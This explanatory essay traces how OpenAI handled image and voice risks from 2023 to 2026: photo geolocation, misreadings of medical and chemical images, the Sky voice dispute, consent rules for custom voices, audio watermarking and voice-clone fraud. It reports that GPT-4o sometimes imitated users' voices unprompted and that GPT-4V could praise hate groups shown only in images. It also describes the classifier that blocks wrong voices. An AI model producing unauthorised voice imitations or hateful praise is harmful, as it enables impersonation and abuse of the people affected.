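A photo can reveal where someone is even if the model doesn't analyse their face. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4V could identify where a photo was taken and reported that in most cases it could identify no more than the city. It concluded that a user was less likely to find someone's precise location "via the model alone". But the name of the city may be enough to endanger a person hiding from a violent former partner.

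The 2023 finding on location covered "the model alone", which is no longer how people use ChatGPT. While working on an answer, o3 and o4-mini could crop or transform an image and search the web. With those tools, a model could enlarge a blurred shop sign in the background, read the name and look up the address, without having to recognise the street. OpenAI reported no location test alongside the image tests for these models, so it is unclear how much more precise they were, and the 2023 finding cannot be relied on for them.

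Refusing to locate any photo would be a poor solution, because the first use OpenAI suggested for image input in 2023 was to photograph a landmark and talk about it. A traveller asking about a landmark and a stalker asking about a stranger's balcony can use the same words, so the model has to judge from the picture and the conversation what the user wants. For ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks, OpenAI set a rule against researching or inferring personal data that people strongly expect to stay private. The agent correctly refused 98.5 per cent of privacy-invading tasks in a test, but OpenAI did not report how many of those tasks, if any, began with a photograph.

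### Scans, molecules and other high-stakes pictures

The launch post's other warning about images concerned people who rely on the model's reading of a picture when a mistake could hurt them. Red teamers had found that GPT-4V gave inconsistent answers about medical scans, confused left and right, and misidentified fentanyl, carfentanil and cocaine from drawings of their chemical structures. It recognised poisonous mushrooms only some of the time, which could be more dangerous than always failing, because a forager might come to trust it.

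When reading diagrams, the model could merge two nearby labels into a nonexistent scientific term or miss a mathematical symbol, and it could present the result in an authoritative tone. Its unreliability also gave a little protection against misuse. When red teamers asked about making dangerous chemicals, the model gave some information, but its mistakes made the answers less useful. That protection disappears as models improve, so it can't replace refusing such requests.

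GPT-4V could explain the Templar cross's historical meaning but not its adoption by American hate groups. It usually refused requests that named a well-known hate group, but could write praise for a group or figure that appeared only in a picture. It was also inconsistent at spotting disinformation, and OpenAI advised against using it to check facts.

OpenAI had judged GPT-4V unfit for any medical use, but in 2026 the company is more open to health questions in general. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists health first among the areas where the company wants people to benefit from AI. OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Astra on HealthBench, a set of health conversations, and corrected the published scores in September 2026 after finding it had set up the test incorrectly.

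The usage policies also changed. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a note by the law firm Baker Donelson on the October 2025 version, quotes a ban on the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license", such as medical advice, unless a licensed professional is suitably involved. The firm read this mainly as an attempt to limit OpenAI's liability and noted that people could still ask ChatGPT medical questions. The November 2026 version is aimed more clearly at businesses, prohibiting them from building or offering AI tools that give other people such advice without a professional's involvement. This would rule out selling an automated diagnosis service but apparently still allow a patient to ask about a rash. Customers also need human review before they automate medical decisions with serious consequences.

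OpenAI's advice on medical scans has hardly changed. In its image FAQ, OpenAI still warns that the model is unsuitable for interpreting specialised images such as CT scans, and that people shouldn't use it for medical advice at all. The warning against medical advice is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's enthusiasm for health elsewhere. Parts of the page may be old, since OpenAI still calls image input a new feature there.

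In one respect, OpenAI now wants its models to do more about danger they see in images than it did in 2023. Under the October 2025 Model Spec, a model that sees something in a user's live video that could cause imminent injury or death should speak up without being asked. OpenAI's example is a person working beneath scaffolding that looks ready to fall. If someone only walks away from a lit stove, the model should stay silent until there is a clear sign of danger, such as black smoke coming from the pan.

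## Preset voices and the risk of impersonation, from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI alone supplied the voice samples for ChatGPT's first voice feature, so it did not have to train a model to refuse impersonation. Users could get ChatGPT to read out almost any sentence, but they could not make it imitate someone they chose, such as their boss. This made the safeguard more reliable than the image refusals, which depended on the model's training.

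But it only covered impersonation that relies on a particular person's voice. A swindler who claims to be calling from a bank's fraud department just needs a voice the customer has never heard, and a warm, trustworthy preset would work well. This became a more practical worry in November 2023, when OpenAI gave developers six preset voices to use in their own products. OpenAI's developer guide, *Text to speech*, requires them to tell listeners that the voice is AI-generated, but swindlers will ignore this rule.

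### The Voice Engine preview

In late 2023 OpenAI began privately testing custom voices, which copy the voice of a person the customer chooses, with a small group of partners. It described the tests in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices*, published on 29 March 2024. HeyGen, a video company, translated its customers' videos in the original speakers' voices. Livox, which makes a communication app for people who cannot speak, used custom voices to offer them less robotic speech. Doctors at Lifespan, a health system affiliated with Brown University, restored the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour. They took the voice sample from a video made for a school project.

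A preset voice would not have helped that patient. But the recording that helped her was also the kind of clip an impersonator might find online, so OpenAI had to rely on rules for its partners. Partners needed the speaker's explicit and informed consent, had to tell audiences that the voices were AI-generated, and could not let their own users create voices. OpenAI also monitored partners' use of the model and watermarked the audio with a hidden signal so that its origin could be traced.

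These rules were workable with a few partners that OpenAI had chosen. Before any wide release, OpenAI wanted a way to verify that speakers were knowingly adding their voices, and a "no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent figures. The list would help politicians and film stars, but ordinary people would not be on it, so only verification could protect them.

OpenAI held back from a wide release, citing the risk of misuse in an election year. The US Federal Communications Commission had made AI-generated voices in automated phone calls illegal the month before, according to Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine*. OpenAI also urged institutions to stop using voices to verify identity for bank accounts. It wanted people to understand where the technology was going "whether we ultimately deploy it widely ourselves or not", a fair acknowledgement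 that the ability would spread even if OpenAI withheld its own model.

### The dispute over Sky

Less than two months later, the actress Scarlett Johansson accused OpenAI of giving ChatGPT a voice like hers. The voice was Sky, one of the five original presets. Johansson had played an AI assistant in the 2013 film *Her*, so people were already inclined to make the comparison.

According to OpenAI's published timeline, Sam Altman spoke to Johansson on 11 September 2023 about becoming a sixth voice for ChatGPT. By then the actress behind Sky had recorded the voice. Johansson declined a week later through her agent, and OpenAI launched Sky and the other four voices on 25 September. On 10 May 2024 Altman asked her team whether she would reconsider. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May, began discussing her concerns with her team on the 15th and withdrew Sky on the 19th.

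*Scarlett Johansson says she's 'shocked, angered and in disbelief'*, an Associated Press report (Grantham-Philips, 2024), gives Johansson's account. She said Altman had told her that her voice would be "comforting to people" who were uneasy with the technology. She found the voice in the GPT-4o demonstration "eerily similar" to hers, and said her closest friends could not tell the difference. Altman posted a single word, "her", on X on the day of the demonstration. Johansson said OpenAI reluctantly took Sky down after her lawyers wrote to ask how the company had made the voice.

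OpenAI replied that Sky was the natural voice of a different actress, that it had cast her before contacting Johansson, and that it had never intended the voice to resemble Johansson's. Altman apologised to Johansson for not communicating better.

The Washington Post then examined the casting in *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show*, which also appeared in The Spokesman-Review. The casting flier asked for nonunion actors with warm, engaging voices who sounded between 25 and 45, but did not ask for anyone like Johansson. The Post listened to short recordings of the first voice test by the actress who voiced Sky and found that her natural voice sounded identical to Sky. Her agent said OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or the film to the actress. Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, said that the chief technology officer, Mira Murati,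 had made the decisions and that Altman was not closely involved.

OpenAI supplied some of these documents and the agent spoke anonymously, but the recordings make it very unlikely that OpenAI cloned Johansson's voice. The recordings are weaker evidence about whether anyone at OpenAI liked Sky because it sounded like her. Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property lawyer, told the Post that Altman's approaches and his "her" post would need explaining in court.

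Mitch Glazier, the head of the Recording Industry Association of America, told The Post that Johansson might have a strong case. He pointed to the singer Bette Midler, who declined to lend her voice to Ford's advertisements in the 1980s. Ford hired an impersonator instead, and Midler sued and won on appeal. The comparison is limited because Ford set out to imitate Midler, while nothing in the casting records suggests that the Sky actress was imitating anyone.

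Even on OpenAI's version of events, the 2023 safeguard of hiring voice actors had a gap. Listeners could still mistake an actress who had agreed to the use of her voice for another woman who had refused. OpenAI's stated principle was that AI voices should not "deliberately mimic" a celebrity, which does not cover accidental resemblance. The no-go list might have ruled out Sky, but OpenAI had suggested it for custom voices, not for its own presets.

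A strict rule against voices that resemble a star's would also take work from people who happen to sound like one, through no fault of their own. The Sky actress said that people who knew her well had never compared her to Johansson, and that the backlash sometimes felt personal because it was "just my natural voice".

### When GPT-4o imitated its users

The 2023 design was hard to misuse partly because the user's voice never got past the transcription step. GPT-4o takes in and produces sound itself, so the model that generates the reply also receives the user's voice. According to the *GPT-4o System Card*, OpenAI gave the model a sample of the preset voice in its initial instructions and trained it on replies in that voice. Using the preset voice was now a learned behaviour, so the model could fail to do it.

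During testing, OpenAI saw rare cases in which GPT-4o replied in an imitation of the user's voice unprompted. OpenAI did not explain why, but one plausible reason is that the model had both voices in its input and sometimes continued with the wrong one. This would be unsettling to hear, but deliberate misuse would be worse, because someone who could trigger the fault by playing a recording of a colleague could use ChatGPT to clone that colleague's voice.

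OpenAI therefore added a classifier, a separate program that checks GPT-4o's audio, as it is produced, against the preset voice the user has chosen. If the voices do not match, the classifier blocks the output and the conversation ends.

OpenAI measured the check's recall, the share of wrong voices it caught, and its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct. Recall was 1.0, or 100%, both in English and in other languages. Precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, so 4% of English alarms and 5% of alarms in other languages interrupted a correct voice.

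The precision figures are a poor guide to how often this happens to real users, because they depend on how many wrong voices were in the test, which OpenAI did not disclose. Suppose half the English test conversations contained one. A precision of 0.96 would then mean about 42 false alarms in every 1,000 normal conversations. If only one real conversation in 1,000 contained a wrong voice, the check would wrongly cut off about 42 people for each wrong voice it caught. The true numbers could be far lower, but OpenAI acknowledged that it was ending more non-English conversations than necessary.

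Recall is the more important figure for impersonation, and a perfect score is reassuring. The test included other preset voices, clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt, and a variety of human recordings. However, OpenAI counted only "meaningful" deviations, without defining them, and gave no sample size. The classifier also doesn't address whether an approved voice resembles a real person's, because it only checks that the output matches the approved voice. It therefore wouldn't have flagged Sky's normal output as a deviation while Sky was an approved voice, which it was until May 2024.

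### Custom voices for businesses

OpenAI later lifted the ban on custom voices for some business customers. In December 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access for organisations that want a distinctive voice for customer service or a brand. OpenAI still limited custom voices to "eligible customers", who must go through its sales team or their account director.

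By autumn 2026, OpenAI required two recordings for each voice. In one, the speaker read a fixed consent sentence in one of 16 languages. The other was a sample of up to 60 seconds for the model to copy, and the two voices had to match. This was close to the verification OpenAI had called for in 2024. A customer could not copy a stranger's voice from a voicemail greeting alone, because the stranger had not read the consent sentence.

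A determined fraudster might use another company's software to produce the consent sentence in the stranger's voice. The eligibility check should discourage this, since customers must first identify themselves to a sales team. But OpenAI could still improve the sentence, which names only OpenAI. Microsoft has speakers give their own name and the name of the company that will use their voice. A recording that names the customer is harder to pass off as consent given to another business.

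The procedure also seems to exclude people like the Lifespan patient. Someone who has lost the ability to speak cannot read a sentence aloud, even if many old recordings survive and the person clearly wants the voice back. OpenAI would have to make an exception for such patients, who are among the people with the best reason to use the technology.

### GPT-Live and watermarked audio

In ChatGPT itself, OpenAI kept to preset voices. When it introduced GPT-Live in July 2026, OpenAI wrote that the model was for conversation rather than voice impersonation, and that safeguards would prevent it from imitating real people. That October, OpenAI added voices for languages including French, Hindi and Korean, according to its release notes.

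The GPT-Live system card contains less evidence about impersonation than GPT-4o's did. Red teamers tested the model without the surrounding safeguards, and OpenAI reported that its behaviour on voice cloning and impersonation was "policy-compliant by default". If so, that is an improvement on GPT-4o, which needed a separate classifier to catch its failures. But OpenAI did not report the number of attempts or the success rate. Its published scores cover areas such as self-harm, illicit behaviour and personal data, but not impersonation, so outsiders cannot tell how thoroughly the red teamers tested for it or whether the model ever failed.

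On 31 July OpenAI began adding SynthID, a watermark developed by Google DeepMind, to supported audio from ChatGPT and its developer tools. Voice Engine already had a watermark, but anyone can now check a file for the new one on a public website. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes the change and the website.

Finding the watermark is good evidence that OpenAI's tools produced the audio, but its absence means very little. According to OpenAI's *Content provenance*, compression can weaken or erase the signal, and the checker does not detect audio from other companies' models. The checker also requires an audio file, so it could help a journalist with a suspicious recording of a politician, but not a parent on the phone with someone who sounds like their child.

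### Voices made from a description

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI gave developers far more freedom over voices than it gave ChatGPT's users. On 10 September, OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) announced a wider selection of voices across accents, dialects and languages. On 16 October, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, all its developer customers became able to create a voice by describing it.

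A developer can specify the accent, apparent age, pitch, roughness and pace of the voice, and save up to 100 voices per organisation. The developer doesn't need a consent recording because the model does not copy a recording. OpenAI forbids children's voices and tells developers not to ask for imitations of named people, public figures or fictional characters. It allows apps to create these voices for their customers, whereas in 2024 it barred its partners from letting individual users create voices.

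A description is a poor way to imitate a particular private person, because hardly anyone could describe a voice precisely enough to fool people who know it. Celebrities are more exposed, because a developer could ask for a breathy, slightly husky American woman in her thirties without naming Johansson. The ban on named imitations does not cover that request, and the result might sound like her. The Sky voice raised the same problem, but now thousands of developers are choosing the voices.

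Scammers who pose as bank employees also have better tools than in 2023. Since 2 November 2026, any organisation using OpenAI's developer platform has been able to connect GPT-Live to outgoing phone calls. Most will use this for appointments and deliveries. OpenAI bans impersonation and monitors for abuse, but a scammer posing as an invented bank employee does not need a cloned voice, so consent recordings and resemblance checks would not catch the scam.

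### Fraud with cloned voices

Meanwhile, criminals obtained the voice-cloning ability that OpenAI had withheld. SmarterArticles' *The Three-Second Theft* (2026) describes a 2025 call to Sharon Brightwell, a retiree in Dover, Florida, from what sounded like her daughter April, crying. The caller said she had hit a pregnant woman while texting and driving. A man posing as April's lawyer then demanded $15,000 in cash for bail and warned Brightwell not to tell the bank what it was for. She handed the money to a courier within the hour, while the real April was at work. The article attributes the crying to software that had copied a fragment of April's voice. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes a similar scam with a different story.

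In April 2026 the FBI gave AI-enabled fraud its own category in its annual report on internet crime for the first time in the report's 26 years, according to SmarterArticles, so the series has no earlier count from which to measure growth. Huffman (2026), in *AI is making financial scams harder to spot*, reports that more than 22,000 complaints to the FBI mentioned AI. Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Scams Drain Household Finances as Fraudsters Target Victims* (2026) notes growing losses among older Americans.

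These figures are not a count of cloned voices. AI scams also include fake video endorsements and machine-written messages, and the complaints depend on what victims noticed. Some people will blame AI for a call from a crying stranger who used none, while others will not realise they heard a clone or will be too embarrassed to report it.

Such cases also reveal little about how often listeners recognise a cloned voice, because people who spot the fake and hang up rarely make the news. They do show that some parents cannot recognise a fake of their own child under pressure. A marketing professor who studies voice and persuasion told Arshad that a familiar voice lowers people's defences. The caller's script also makes the fake harder to detect. Crying can hide flaws in the copy, and in Brightwell's case the "lawyer" took over the call before she could talk much with her supposed daughter.

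Advice to families therefore no longer depends on their recognizing a fake voice by ear. Arshad's expert recommends agreeing on a safe word, and Huffman suggests hanging up and placing the call yourself. Both methods work whichever company's software produced the voice.

OpenAI's restraint probably does little to prevent frauds like the one against Brightwell. A professional criminal who can copy a voice elsewhere from a few seconds of audio has no reason to apply for a custom voice. The restraint should do more against casual misuse by, for example, a bored teenager or a vindictive former partner, who would press a cloning button in an app they already had but would not look for a specialised tool. Because so many people use ChatGPT's voice features, leaving out that button could prevent a good deal of harm.

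Restraint was also more useful when fewer people had the technology. OpenAI had a working model in late 2022 and used some of the time before others caught up to warn policymakers, though it did not advise banks until March 2024. By late 2026 others have caught up, and preventing the more serious frauds depends mainly on whether banks and families have changed how they check who is calling.
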